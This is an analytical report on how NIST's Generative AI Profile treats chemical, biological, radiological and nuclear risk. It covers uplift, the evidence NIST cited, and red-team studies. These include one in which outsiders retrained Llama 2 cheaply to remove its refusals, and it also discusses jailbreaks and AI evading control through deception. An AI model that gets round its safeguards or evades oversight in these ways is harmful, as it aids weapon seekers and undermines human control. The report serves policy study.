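# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in the NIST Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)

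## Background: the Profile, CBRN weapons and the idea of uplift

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, released the Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile (NIST AI 600-1) on 26 July 2024. The Profile is a voluntary guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning models that learn patterns in text, images or other data and produce new content of the same kind. The first of its twelve risk categories, "CBRN Information or Capabilities", concerns the chance that generative AI makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons easier to obtain or design.

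NIST mainly works on measurement. It provides calibrations, reference materials and technical standards that industry adopts because they are useful. It does not license AI models and cannot forbid a company from releasing one. The Profile is therefore advice, and a company can ignore it without breaking any rule.

### The AI RMF and its profiles

The Profile is a companion to a more general document, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST released in January 2023. Congress had called for such a framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The core of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) consists of four functions, named Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Govern applies to everything an organisation does about AI risk, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life.

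Data Science & Engineering Experts' *NIST AI RMF 1.0 × Financial Services Implementation Guide* (2026), a consultancy's guide for banks, explains the four functions in plainer terms. Govern means setting policies, accountability and risk tolerance (the level of risk an organisation has decided it will accept). Map means working out the context and possible impacts before anyone builds or buys the system. Measure means testing, and Manage means treating and monitoring the risks found. At a company with a new language model (an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers in text), leadership might first decide how much help with a weapon would be too much. Staff would then list the ways the model could give such help and test whether it does. If the help exceeded the limit, the company would restrict the model or hold it back.

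A profile applies this scheme to one setting or technology. The one at issue here, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), is "cross-sectoral", so a hospital, a bank and an AI developer can all use it. NIST describes the twelve risks first and then offers a long set of numbered suggested actions under the four functions. Besides CBRN, the risks are:

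- confabulation (false content, confidently stated)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance on AI
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration, which concerns parts and data from outside suppliers

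NIST suggests in a footnote that the twelve risks could be grouped into technical failures, misuse by humans and harms to society at large, with CBRN under misuse.

NIST defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. A CBRN attack is rare but could do enormous harm, unlike most of the Profile's other eleven risks, which are common and limited in scale. A finding that AI changes the likelihood of an attack only slightly therefore does not by itself show that the risk is small. NIST also confined the Profile to risks that already had some empirical evidence behind them in 2024, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced future systems. The CBRN category fits that rule a little awkwardly, since NIST describes the danger as something that may come "in the future".

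### Executive Order 14110 and the dual-use foundation model

NIST wrote the Profile in response to Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden issued on 30 October 2023. Section 4.1(a)(i)(A) directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, to develop a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI within 270 days. NIST released the Profile on the 270th day. Another item in the same section called for guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, including in biosecurity.

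The order also introduced a legal category, the "dual-use foundation model". Under Section 3(k), a model belonged to it if it met all of these conditions:

- its developers trained it on broad data, generally with self-supervision (a method in which the model learns from the data itself, without human labels)
- it had at least tens of billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts
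- people could apply it across a wide range of contexts
- it performed at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to perform at a high level, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety

The order then gave three examples of such tasks. The first was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, synthesise, acquire or use CBRN weapons. The other two were powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control through deception. The definition applied even to models with safeguards meant to stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities.

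In the Profile's first footnote, NIST quotes this definition but stops after "a wide range of contexts", leaving out the whole last condition and its CBRN example. No ellipsis marks the cut, so a reader who knows only the footnote would take "dual-use" to mean large and general-purpose. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, was more careful and noted in its own glossary that not every foundation model displays dual-use abilities. NIST's omission does little practical harm because its list puts CBRN first anyway. But the missing words contain the clearest short statement of the government's worry, and they specify that the worry was about non-experts.

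### What holds an attacker back

"CBRN" groups together four quite different problems. An attacker needs knowledge, materials, equipment and practical skill, and which of these is scarcest varies by weapon type. An AI system that mostly supplies information should matter more where information is scarce.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case where information is not enough to build a weapon. The general physics has been public for decades, but even a private group with excellent technical advice could not build one without fissile material. This material is hard to get because producing it takes large industrial plants and states guard it closely.

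A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Building one takes much less technical knowledge than building a nuclear weapon, so advice adds less. The attacker's main problem is to obtain material that governments license and track, and then to survive handling it. The likely result is contamination, panic and an expensive clean-up, with far fewer deaths than a nuclear explosion would cause.

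The barriers to chemical weapons are more evenly spread. Much of the underlying chemistry is in the open literature, but governments control important starting materials, and the work can easily injure or kill the person doing it. A chemical does not multiply, so an attacker who wants to harm many people has to make a lot of it and then spread it. Each stage requires skills that reading alone does not teach.

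Biological weapons worry AI researchers most. The equipment and many of the materials are also used in ordinary medicine and research, which makes them harder to control than fissile material. Organisms reproduce, so a small amount can become a large one, and a contagious disease can spread far beyond the people first exposed. Lack of knowledge and practical skill is therefore a more important barrier to making these weapons. Part of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and which written instructions convey poorly. Specialists disagree about how much of it an AI tutor could replace, and much of the research on AI and CBRN weapons is meant to settle that question.

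Executive Order 14110 already treated biology as a special case. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, developers had to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold in the Federal Register text was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Companies also had to report what their red-teaming (testing in which people act as adversaries) had found about lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors. The order set no equivalent interim requirement for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Profile's title for the category names all four kinds of weapon, but NIST mentions only chemical and biological agents when it discusses the barriers that attackers face. Its reassurances therefore do not automatically apply to nuclear and radiological weapons, though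 the barriers to those weapons give separate grounds for some reassurance.

### Uplift

Researchers ask about uplift, which is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Asking only whether the system can produce dangerous information is not very useful when a library can too. NIST makes the underlying point in a footnote about bias elsewhere in the Profile, where it observes that the notion of harm presumes a baseline that the harmful factor makes worse.

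In an invented example, 200 people without scientific training attempt the same difficult planning exercise. Half of them, the comparison group, may use only the internet. The other half may also use a language model. Ten people in the comparison group succeed and fifteen in the other, so the uplift is five percentage points. Saying that the model made success 1.5 times as likely describes the same result but sounds much worse. Without the comparison group, the organisers could report only that 15 out of 100 people succeeded with a model's help, when about ten of them would probably have succeeded without it.

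Chance also makes the result hard to interpret. With a hundred people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval for that five-point difference runs from roughly minus 4 to plus 14 points, so the result is compatible with a useless model and with one that more than doubles the success rate. Researchers would need nearly 700 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of this size. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" from a small trial is therefore weak evidence and does not show that the model provides no uplift.

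Success at one step also does not guarantee success at the whole attack. Suppose that an attack requires a plan, materials and laboratory work, and that a person has independent chances of 50%, 10% and 10% of succeeding at each. The chance of completing all three is 0.5%. If a model raises the chance of success at planning to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9%. A very large uplift in planning, 40 percentage points, adds only 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance. But the attack is also 1.8 times as likely as before, and for a sufficiently terrible attack that ratio may matter more. If the person cannot get the materials, the overall chance is zero with or without the model. The interpretation of any test therefore depends heavily on the barriers described above.

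AI can increase the number of people able to do harm or the worst harm anyone can do, and these two risks call for different evidence. Suppose 1,000 people could carry out a certain attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of attempting it in a given year. There would be about one attempt per century on average. If AI raises the number of capable people to 10,000, and the newcomers are as likely to try, there would be about one per decade. If AI leaves the number at 1,000 but lets each attack kill ten times as many people, expected deaths also rise tenfold, but attacks remain as rare as before.

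The order's phrase about non-experts describes the first danger. Trials with novices provide direct evidence about that danger but very little about the second, which depends on what skilled people could do with better tools. These include design tools, which are specialised AI systems trained on scientific data to help design molecules, proteins or genomes. A language model could contribute to both dangers, for instance by tutoring a beginner and by saving a trained scientist months of work.

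### The standing of the Profile today

President Trump revoked the order behind the Profile, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. It is one of dozens of items listed in his order *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), which also instructed two White House councils to review what agencies had done under the revoked orders. Within days, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to identify actions taken under the Biden order that conflicted with a new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as appropriate. Neither of Trump's orders mentions the Profile.

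NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still presents the Profile as a document that can help organisations identify the risks of generative AI. The Profile was never binding, so the revocation removed the instruction to write it but did not change the status of its advice. The definition of a dual-use foundation model lost its force with the order, although the Profile's footnote still cites it. A newer category, "covered frontier models", has partly replaced that definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Executive Order 14409 of 2026 created this category and expanded voluntary national security oversight of these models without requiring a licence.

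The AI RMF has a firmer legal basis because it derives from the Act of 2020, but NIST states that it is being revised. On its resource site, NIST links the revision to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. CBRN weapons are not among these topics, but several of the Profile's other categories are closely related to them, notably information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The Profile could therefore become inconsistent with the revised framework even if its CBRN text stays the same. NIST's notices concern the framework and give no date for a new version of the Profile.

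NIST is still working on further profiles, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. Its topic page on AI, last modified on 30 September 2026, is now headed *Super intelligence* (2017) but still lists the AI RMF. The new heading follows an executive order of 29 September that told federal agencies to change their terminology. As Dickey reported in *AI by any other name?*, existing legal definitions stay the same.

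## What the Profile says about CBRN risk

NIST describes CBRN risk in two places in the Profile: a one-sentence definition in the list of twelve risks, and Section 2.1, which has eight sentences in four short paragraphs (about 300 words). The list is alphabetical, so CBRN's place at the top doesn't mean that NIST ranks it above the other risks.

### The definition

NIST defines the category as "eased access to or synthesis of materially nefarious information or design capabilities" related to CBRN weapons "or other dangerous materials or agents". The word "eased" implies a comparison with how hard access or synthesis would be without AI, so the definition is about uplift, although NIST does not use that term here.

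In the definition, "synthesis" refers to information, so it must mean collecting scattered facts and combining them into something usable. Chemists use the word for making a substance. NIST uses both senses in Section 2.1, a few lines apart.

"Materially nefarious" is harder to interpret because information has no intentions. A paper on how a disease spreads can help both vaccine developers and attackers. NIST does not define the phrase and postponed its glossary. The phrase probably means information that would make a real difference to someone planning harm, which would exclude most textbook chemistry. But a cautious lawyer could read it as any information with an obvious connection to a weapon, and a company that followed this reading would have to stop its model from answering many more questions.

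The phrase "design capabilities" extends the definition beyond existing information to include, for example, a system's ability to propose a molecule nobody has made before. The closing phrase, "other dangerous materials or agents", extends it further and sets no minimum level of harm, so taken literally it would include many cleaning products.

### Section 2.1, claim by claim

The section opens with a forecast that "in the future" generative AI may make it easier for malicious actors to get CBRN weapons, or the knowledge, materials, tools and technologies that could help them design, develop, produce or use such weapons. NIST gives no date or probability, and because the forecast says only that this "may" happen, no later event could prove it wrong. Only this sentence and the last one in the section apply to all four kinds of weapon. The sentences between them concern biology, or biology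 and chemistry together.

The second sentence combines a factual claim with another forecast. The claim is that knowledge about biological and chemical threats is often already public. NIST does not try to measure how often, but the claim sets the baseline for what follows, since a model adds little by revealing what anyone can look up. The forecast is that language models could still help people analyse and combine this knowledge, particularly people without scientific training. For example, a model might help a beginner find the ten papers that matter among five hundred. On this account, the danger to watch for is more that a model will explain public facts well than that it will disclose a secret.

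The only research results in the Profile's CBRN section come from studies of language models' outputs on creating biological threats and planning attacks. The studies found that these outputs gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries". NIST infers that the best models at the time of the studies did not substantially increase the "operational likelihood" of an attack.

The Profile cites research finding that language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what search engines already provide. It takes this to suggest that the models available at the time did not substantially increase the likelihood of such an attack. The finding is better supported than this inference, because it covers only biology, planning and models of that date, while the inference extends from written plans to actual attacks. A test of planning would miss any help a model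 could give with the laboratory work itself.

The word "minimal" is also a little too confident, because it describes a small effect, and small trials often leave the size of an effect uncertain. Specialists in biological threats at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security raised a similar concern in *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC*, a comment dated 2 June 2024 on the draft Profile. They noted that in OpenAI's study, experts with access to GPT-4, then the company's leading model, had scored higher on all five measures of planning, though not by a statistically significant margin. They took this as a hint that later models might really help, and added that none of the small studies so far had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant material such as the virology literature.

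NIST next claims that making and using chemical or biological agents "will continue to require" expertise, materials and infrastructure. This is hard to fault as a description of 2024. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, the UN Office of Counter-Terrorism similarly holds that non-state groups must obtain dangerous agents, technical know-how and a means of delivery to carry out CBRN terrorism. But "will continue" is a prediction, the least hedged in the section, and NIST gives no argument for it.

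The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave reasons to doubt NIST's claim that making and using chemical or biological agents will continue to require expertise, materials and infrastructure. Machines were doing a growing share of laboratory work, and researchers could rent time on some of them remotely. Language models had also shown some ability to direct laboratory robots without special training. The Center concluded that a lack of tacit knowledge and resources was probably becoming less of a barrier. NIST's claim could still be true, because someone would have to own the equipment and know how to run it. But the claim is less reassuring than it looks, because that person need not be the attacker.

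In the fifth sentence, NIST writes that the impact of AI on chemical and biological misuse will depend on which barriers matter most to malicious actors and how well AI can help with them. NIST leaves both questions open and even treats it as uncertain whether access to information is a key barrier. This is the most useful sentence in the section, but it weakens the reassurance two sentences earlier, because minimal help with planning is reassuring about attacks only to the extent that planning was the step where AI might have made the difference.

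NIST also forecasts that chemical and biological design tools "may augment design capabilities" in those fields beyond what text-based models can provide. It says that as the tools improve, it will be important to assess whether people could use them for harm, for example to conceive and design new harmful agents. It is not obvious that the Profile covers these tools. NIST explains in the first footnote that "generative AI" in the document generally means generative foundation models, which are large models with a wide range of uses, but it describes design tools as "highly specialized". The tools do fit the broader definition of generative AI in Executive Order 14110, quoted in the same footnote, because a model that proposes new proteins produces new content resembling its training data. Even so, a small company with a single-purpose protein model could reasonably be unsure whether the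 Profile applies to it.

In the last sentence of the Profile's CBRN section, NIST writes that some of the capabilities described are beyond existing tools, but that assessments of the risk would improve by monitoring how far AI tools can help with planning CBRN weapons and what data and tools generative AI systems can connect to. "Some" implies that other capabilities were already within reach in July 2024, but NIST does not specify which. The advice to monitor connections is good, because a language model connected to a design tool or to laboratory equipment may be able to do things that neither can do alone. However, NIST does not assign any of the monitoring to anyone.

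NIST follows the four paragraphs with a line that lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI affected by the risk as "Safe" and "Explainable and Interpretable". The second is a strange choice, since an attacker would benefit from a model that explains itself well. "Secure and Resilient" is absent, although NIST attaches it to the category of dangerous, violent or hateful content. In the section on that category, NIST discusses jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and notes that it is also relevant to CBRN. Section 2.1 does not mention safeguards, so anyone who reads only the CBRN pages will miss the connection.

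### The four linked sources

NIST supports the section with links to four works. Their order and their subjects indicate which claims they belong to:

- Soice and colleagues' *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023) goes with the claim about people without scientific training. It is a demonstration without a comparison group.
- OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) goes with the finding of minimal assistance. It compares people who had a model with people who had only the internet.
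- *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), by Mouton and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, goes with the same finding and uses the same kind of comparison.
- Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) goes with the passage on design tools. It is an analysis of how their risks differ from those of language models, and not an experiment.

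All four sources linked in the section are about biology, so it has no linked source for its claims about chemical weapons or for anything it implies about radiological or nuclear weapons. No work in the Profile's reference list is about radiological or nuclear weapons.

The reference list also does not match the section. NIST links to OpenAI's study in the text but leaves it out of the list, where the only OpenAI entries are two general documents about GPT-4. Anyone working from a printed copy would find only one of the two studies behind the finding of minimal assistance. Urbina and colleagues' *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) is in the list, but Section 2.1 does not link to it. The paper reports a computational experiment on the design of toxic chemicals and would have been the obvious support for the chemical half of the passage on design tools. Both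 omissions look like editing slips, but the second leaves the claim about design tools resting on an argument when an experiment was available.

### The Profile's own rule about evidence

Whether the CBRN category satisfies NIST's rule against speculative risks depends on what NIST means by "an existing empirical evidence base".

The Profile's requirement of empirical evidence could mean that researchers have measured a risk, or that they have found AI making the danger worse. Biological planning with language models meets the first standard, because two controlled comparisons existed when NIST wrote. Under the second, the CBRN category is hard to justify, because NIST summarizes those comparisons as showing that the models hardly helped. The main remaining evidence would be Soice and colleagues' demonstration, which had no comparison group and so cannot establish uplift. Radiological and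 nuclear weapons meet neither standard, since NIST cites no research on them.

The rule would also have excluded the forecast that opens Section 2.1 if applied strictly. It would have left a much smaller category, perhaps one on biological information from language models, with a note that the effect so far looked slight.

NIST had good reason not to apply its rule strictly. The executive order behind the Profile gave CBRN weapons as its first example of a serious danger from AI, so NIST would have had to explain leaving them out of a list of twelve risks. The harm is also severe enough to justify attention before the evidence is complete. But NIST could have avoided the conflict by stating that it was making an exception for a rare and catastrophic risk. Without that statement, a company short of money could cite NIST's rule and wording as grounds for delaying CBRN testing.

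### From the April draft to the final text

NIST posted a draft of the Profile on 29 April 2024 and asked for public comments by 2 June (NIST, 2024). It released the final version less than eight weeks after that deadline. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted the draft's definition and part of its description. *What life sciences companies need to know about NIST’s new AI guidance* (DiAngelo, 2024) quotes other phrases from the draft. The table compares these quotations with the final text.

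| | Draft, April 2024 | Final text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "CBRN Information" | "CBRN Information or Capabilities" |
| What AI changes | "lowered barriers to entry or eased access to" information | "eased access to or synthesis of" information or design capabilities |
| Other hazards included | "other dangerous biological materials" | "other dangerous materials or agents" |
| Timing | AI "may increasingly facilitate eased access" to information | "In the future", AI "may enable" easier access |
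| Design tools | might help to create new weapons, "posing risks to society or national security" | "may augment design capabilities"; assessing the potential for harm "will be important" |
| Monitoring | "should be carefully monitored" | "would be enhanced by monitoring" |

NIST widened the category by adding capabilities and by no longer restricting the other hazards to biological ones, but it made the description less urgent. The wording changed from "increasingly", which suggests a trend already under way, to "in the future", which suggests that it has yet to start. NIST also removed the statement that design tools could pose risks to society or national security.

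The draft also gave a useful reason for treating design tools differently from language models. NIST was worried about design tools because the information they might generate "is not likely to be publicly available". Language models, by contrast, would mostly explain what is already public. The final text still distinguishes the two kinds of system but no longer gives this reason.

The new wording on monitoring matters less than it first appears to, because the Profile is voluntary and NIST puts its recommendations in the numbered suggested actions of the following section. The earlier "should be carefully monitored" is a vague recommendation, while "would be enhanced by monitoring" only describes a benefit. An editor might have softened the sentence just to keep advice out of the descriptive part, but that would not explain why NIST wrote, in the neighbouring passage on design tools, that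 assessing their potential for harm "will be important".

### Too broad and too narrow

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued that the name "CBRN Information" and its definition were both too broad and too narrow. They were too broad because much information "related to" CBRN weapons, such as general facts about a disease that also occurs in nature, does not make an attack more likely. The phrase "dangerous biological materials" was also too broad, since it could apply to a laboratory chemical that gives one person a severe allergic reaction as well as to a pathogen that could start a pandemic.

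They were too narrow because AI can contribute to an attack without supplying information in the ordinary sense. The centre's main example was automated laboratory equipment able to make a pathogen from scratch. The centre also worried about a model that tutors a novice through the practical difficulties of biology. It thought the draft was "anchored" on language models and neglected systems for genetic design and running laboratories.

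The centre proposed renaming the category "CBRN Capabilities", with easier access to information as one capability among several. The definition would cover AI capabilities that could enable society-wide harm to people, animals, plants or the environment. This would answer both complaints, because the severity threshold excludes trivial cases and the word "capabilities" covers the robots and the tutors. It would also focus limited testing budgets on the worst outcomes. The centre considered it especially important to manage AI that makes it much easier to bring back dangerous viruses that no longer circulate or to create new pathogens able to cause a pandemic.

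For a fuller list of capabilities, the centre referred NIST to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, published in May 2024. The current capabilities in the report were easier access to information, easier access to hands-on expertise, and a higher ceiling on what is possible. The future ones included more capable general models and their connection to specialised tools and automated laboratories. NIST used the report in the final Profile as a basis for grouping the twelve risks. However, hands-on expertise, a current concern in the report, does not appear in Section 2.1 as something AI might provide.

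The centre also asked NIST to divide the category into four, one for each kind of weapon, either as well as renaming it or instead. It argued that an organisation would take quite different steps against the misuse of a biological design tool than against nuclear risks, and that biological tools were advancing quickly while radiological and nuclear ones were not. However, the centre stated that its expertise was in biology and that it was not commenting on the other threats, so it had authority on only one side of that comparison. The final text of Section 2.1 gives a better reason for the division. Its reassurance comes entirely from studies of biological planning, but under a single heading readers could easily mistake this for a finding about all four kinds of weapon. On the other hand, the Profile also has to serve hospitals and banks, most of which will never build a model that could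 help with any of these weapons and would gain little from three extra categories. A sentence on each kind of weapon within the one category would have met most of the need.

NIST's final text partly matches the centre's requests. NIST added "Capabilities" to the category's name and "design capabilities" to its definition. It also kept "Information" in the name, so the change addresses the complaint that the category was too narrow but not the complaint that it was too broad. NIST set no severity threshold and did not divide the category. It broadened the phrase about dangerous materials even further, though the centre had criticised it as poorly defined. The final text does not cover automated laboratories unless they count among the "relevant data and tools" to which an AI system might connect, a phrase that was already in the draft.

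The overlap does not show that the comment caused the changes. NIST lists about 80 submissions on the draft, including ones from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the evaluation group METR. Any of the commenters, or NIST's own staff, could have suggested a similar change. The centre had also written to NIST about severe biological risks in February 2024, before the draft existed.

### Complacency or caution

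One early objection to the draft was that its tone was complacent. According to this objection, NIST repeated RAND's reassuring result without mentioning that it applied only to models accessed through a developer's own service, and then asked only for careful monitoring. The distinction matters because a developer can build refusals into such a service and watch how people use it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy and alter it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security noted that outsiders had removed the safeguards from published models at modest expense. A model that refuses some questions will usually help an attacker less than the same model without refusals, so testing only the version with refusals may understate the danger of the version without them.

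The final Section 2.1 does not discuss how the availability of model weights affects CBRN risk. Elsewhere, the Profile lists the availability of model weights among the characteristics that affect whether a risk is present, but it does not apply this point to CBRN.

The Department of Homeland Security was more worried than NIST. On the day NIST posted its draft, the department released a report on the same subject. Barr (2024) reported for ABC News that the department expected AI to make it easier to "conceptualize and conduct" attacks of all four kinds. The department also warned that gaps in biological and chemical security regulation, combined with wider use of AI tools, could make dangerous research outcomes, intentional or accidental, more likely.

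NIST still had good reason to be cautious. Its authority comes from measurement, and in July 2024 the only controlled comparisons it cited had found no clear effect. If it had announced a large danger based on a demonstration without a comparison group, it would have gone beyond its evidence and made its later warnings easier to dismiss. It also limited its finding to models available "at the time these studies were conducted". Those models are now long out of date, so a company that quotes the finding to defend a current model is misusing it. The unqualified prediction about expertise and infrastructure is harder to defend, because NIST could have hedged it as carefully as the rest.

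NIST also addressed misuse outside Section 2.1. Together with the final Profile, it published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a separate guide from its AI Safety Institute. NIST said the guide would help developers reduce the risks of systems that people can use for good or ill. Given this separate guide, 300 words in a general profile look less like neglect. The argument about scope continued, though. After NIST revised the guide and added an appendix, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) again objected that the guidance was "anchored" on the biological risks of language models.

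## Demonstrations without a comparison group

In the earliest studies of language models and biological weapons, testers asked a model for help with a harmful task and reported what it produced. NIST links to one of these studies as the source for its claim about people without scientific training.

This design can show that a model will supply a certain kind of information, how readily it refuses, and what mistakes it makes. One clear example can refute a developer's claim that its model never gives such help. But a demonstration measures only the success rate with the model, and calculating uplift also requires the rate without it. If 80% of testers succeed with a model, the uplift could be anything from plus 80 percentage points, if nobody would have succeeded without it, to minus 20, if everybody would have. Uplift can be negative because a model that invents facts can mislead people.

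Without a comparison group, failure is more informative than success. If nobody in a group with access to both a model and the internet succeeds, the model cannot have raised that group's success rate, although a small group may have failed by chance.

Some researchers call the quantity missing from these studies "marginal risk". *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) defines it, for models that anyone can download, as the extra risk of misuse compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. Its survey of earlier research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, disinformation and other kinds of misuse found that most studies had not clearly assessed it. The choice of baseline also matters. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that many small increases in marginal risk could add up to a large one. For example, ten releases that each raised an attacker's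 chance of success by 10% would together multiply it by about 2.6, but comparing each release with the previous one would show only a small increase.

### The MIT classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023), the study that NIST links to, describes an exercise in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four people, and anyone with graduate-level scientific training did not take part. The groups had one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer, with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models.

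Within the hour, the chatbots had suggested candidate viruses, outlined how scientists produce them, pointed to published methods, and advised on materials and services. They offered most of this freely. Soice and colleagues concluded that once researchers have credibly identified any pandemic-class agents, language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible", even to people with very little laboratory experience.

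That is a forecast, and Soice and colleagues were more cautious about the present. They wrote that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process of reliably causing a pandemic, and certainly not in an hour. They attributed this mainly to how little is publicly known about which viruses would cause one, and less to weak models or strong safeguards.

The methods section describes the work as a qualitative classroom exercise that lacked repeated prompts and detailed records. The paper relies on what each group reported at the end of the hour. Students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is unclear how much those searches contributed. They had already heard experts discuss biological risks, which probably helped them ask better questions than most beginners would.

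Soice and colleagues, who ran the exercise, checked the answers to some extent. They judged that the chatbots had found the same methods an expert would choose, and they noted a technical requirement that the chatbots had missed. But they judged only whether the answers were plausible. Nobody tested whether a novice could have acted on the advice, and the students ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to guide them through a procedure.

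Some of the paper's recommendations depend more on its evidence than others. It recommends screening all orders for synthetic DNA, which would be sensible even if AI added nothing to the risk, because screening would also hinder an attacker who had learned everything from a library. It also recommends removing the most dangerous publications from training data. Soice and colleagues estimated that this would exclude under 1% of the papers in PubMed, a large index of biomedical research. Those papers would remain available elsewhere, so the benefit depends on whether a model would help an attacker more than the papers alone, which the exercise did not measure.

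### A model with its refusals removed

Four months later, an overlapping team studied what happens when a developer publishes a model's weights. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants spent one to three hours trying to learn how to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest language model with public weights. One was Meta's original release, and outsiders had retrained the other to stop it refusing requests.

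The participants had to state their pretended malicious aims openly. Gopal and colleagues reasoned that a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse any dangerous request, and that Meta's version could represent such a model only if the requests were blatant. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Meta's version almost always refused, while the altered version almost always tried to help.

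The researchers then compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information needed. Even with both the altered model and web search, nobody had obtained all of it, though one participant came very close. This is only weak reassurance, because if one in ten such people could succeed, there would still be about a one-in-six chance that nobody in a group of 17 would.

The study compares a model that refuses with one that does not. This measures the effect of refusals, and the result was nearly certain once participants had stated their intentions. To measure uplift, the study would have needed a group using only a search engine. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made this point in a footnote to its comment on NIST's draft, adding that Gopal and colleagues had not formally evaluated how effective the altered model was.

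Gopal and colleagues also tested the altered model themselves. It could supply each piece of information that participants had missed, if asked the right question. It could also guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, but only if the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers, which a novice usually cannot do. Participants wasted considerable time on facts and references the model had invented. The researchers had also trained the altered model further on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference. This is slight evidence against the fear that such training makes a model much more dangerous, but the extra training cost only about $20 and the model is now very old.

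The best-supported finding is that a model's refusals offer little protection once its weights are public. Gopal and colleagues estimated that the retraining that removed Llama 2's refusals cost about $200, while training the original model cost several million. They also concluded, more broadly, that releasing the weights of more capable future models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons. That conclusion depends on a forecast of how capable the models will become, which no experiment on Llama 2 could provide. Gopal and colleagues accepted that existing models had arguably not yet crossed the threshold at which unrestricted release does more harm than good.

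### Expert red-teaming of GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, which is a developer's account of a model's risks and safety testing. From August 2022, OpenAI recruited outside experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk, who tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could help someone seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system card is therefore the closest thing to evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons in NIST's reference list, although NIST does not link to it in the CBRN section.

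The testers also informally compared GPT-4 with search engines by putting a set of questions to both. They found that research was quicker with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours without losing accuracy. OpenAI did not publish the number of questions, the times or the method of judging accuracy. It also did not say whether the same person researched a question both ways, in which case the second attempt would be quicker. Even so, this is the only direct evidence in the three studies that a model offered any advantage over a search engine, and that advantage was speed.

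OpenAI concluded that information from GPT-4 would be most useful to people without access to formal scientific training. This was the experts' judgement, as no novices took part, and some of their other findings make it less certain. GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, or contained errors that could delay or ruin a project. Longer answers were more likely to contain errors, and wrong answers often sounded persuasive. A beginner might lose weeks to an error that a specialist could spot in minutes. The testers also could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances, though it readily modified some known ones.

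In a separate test, one expert connected GPT-4 to several chemistry tools, and the combined system found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI warned that the same approach could work for dangerous compounds. This supports NIST's advice to monitor what AI systems can connect to, but this test also lacked a comparison, such as a chemist using the same tools without GPT-4.

### Public information and the value of a tutor

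*Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2023, proposes two conditions for evidence that openly released models contribute to biological weapons. The model must provide information that people cannot easily get elsewhere, and the lack of that information must be a significant obstacle to making a weapon. The essay applies the first condition to the GPT-4 system card, arguing that the model's ability to modify compounds already described online is, if anything, evidence that it adds little to what the internet provides. This is a reasonable reading of that one result, but the time saved in the comparison with search engines suggests that the model does add something.

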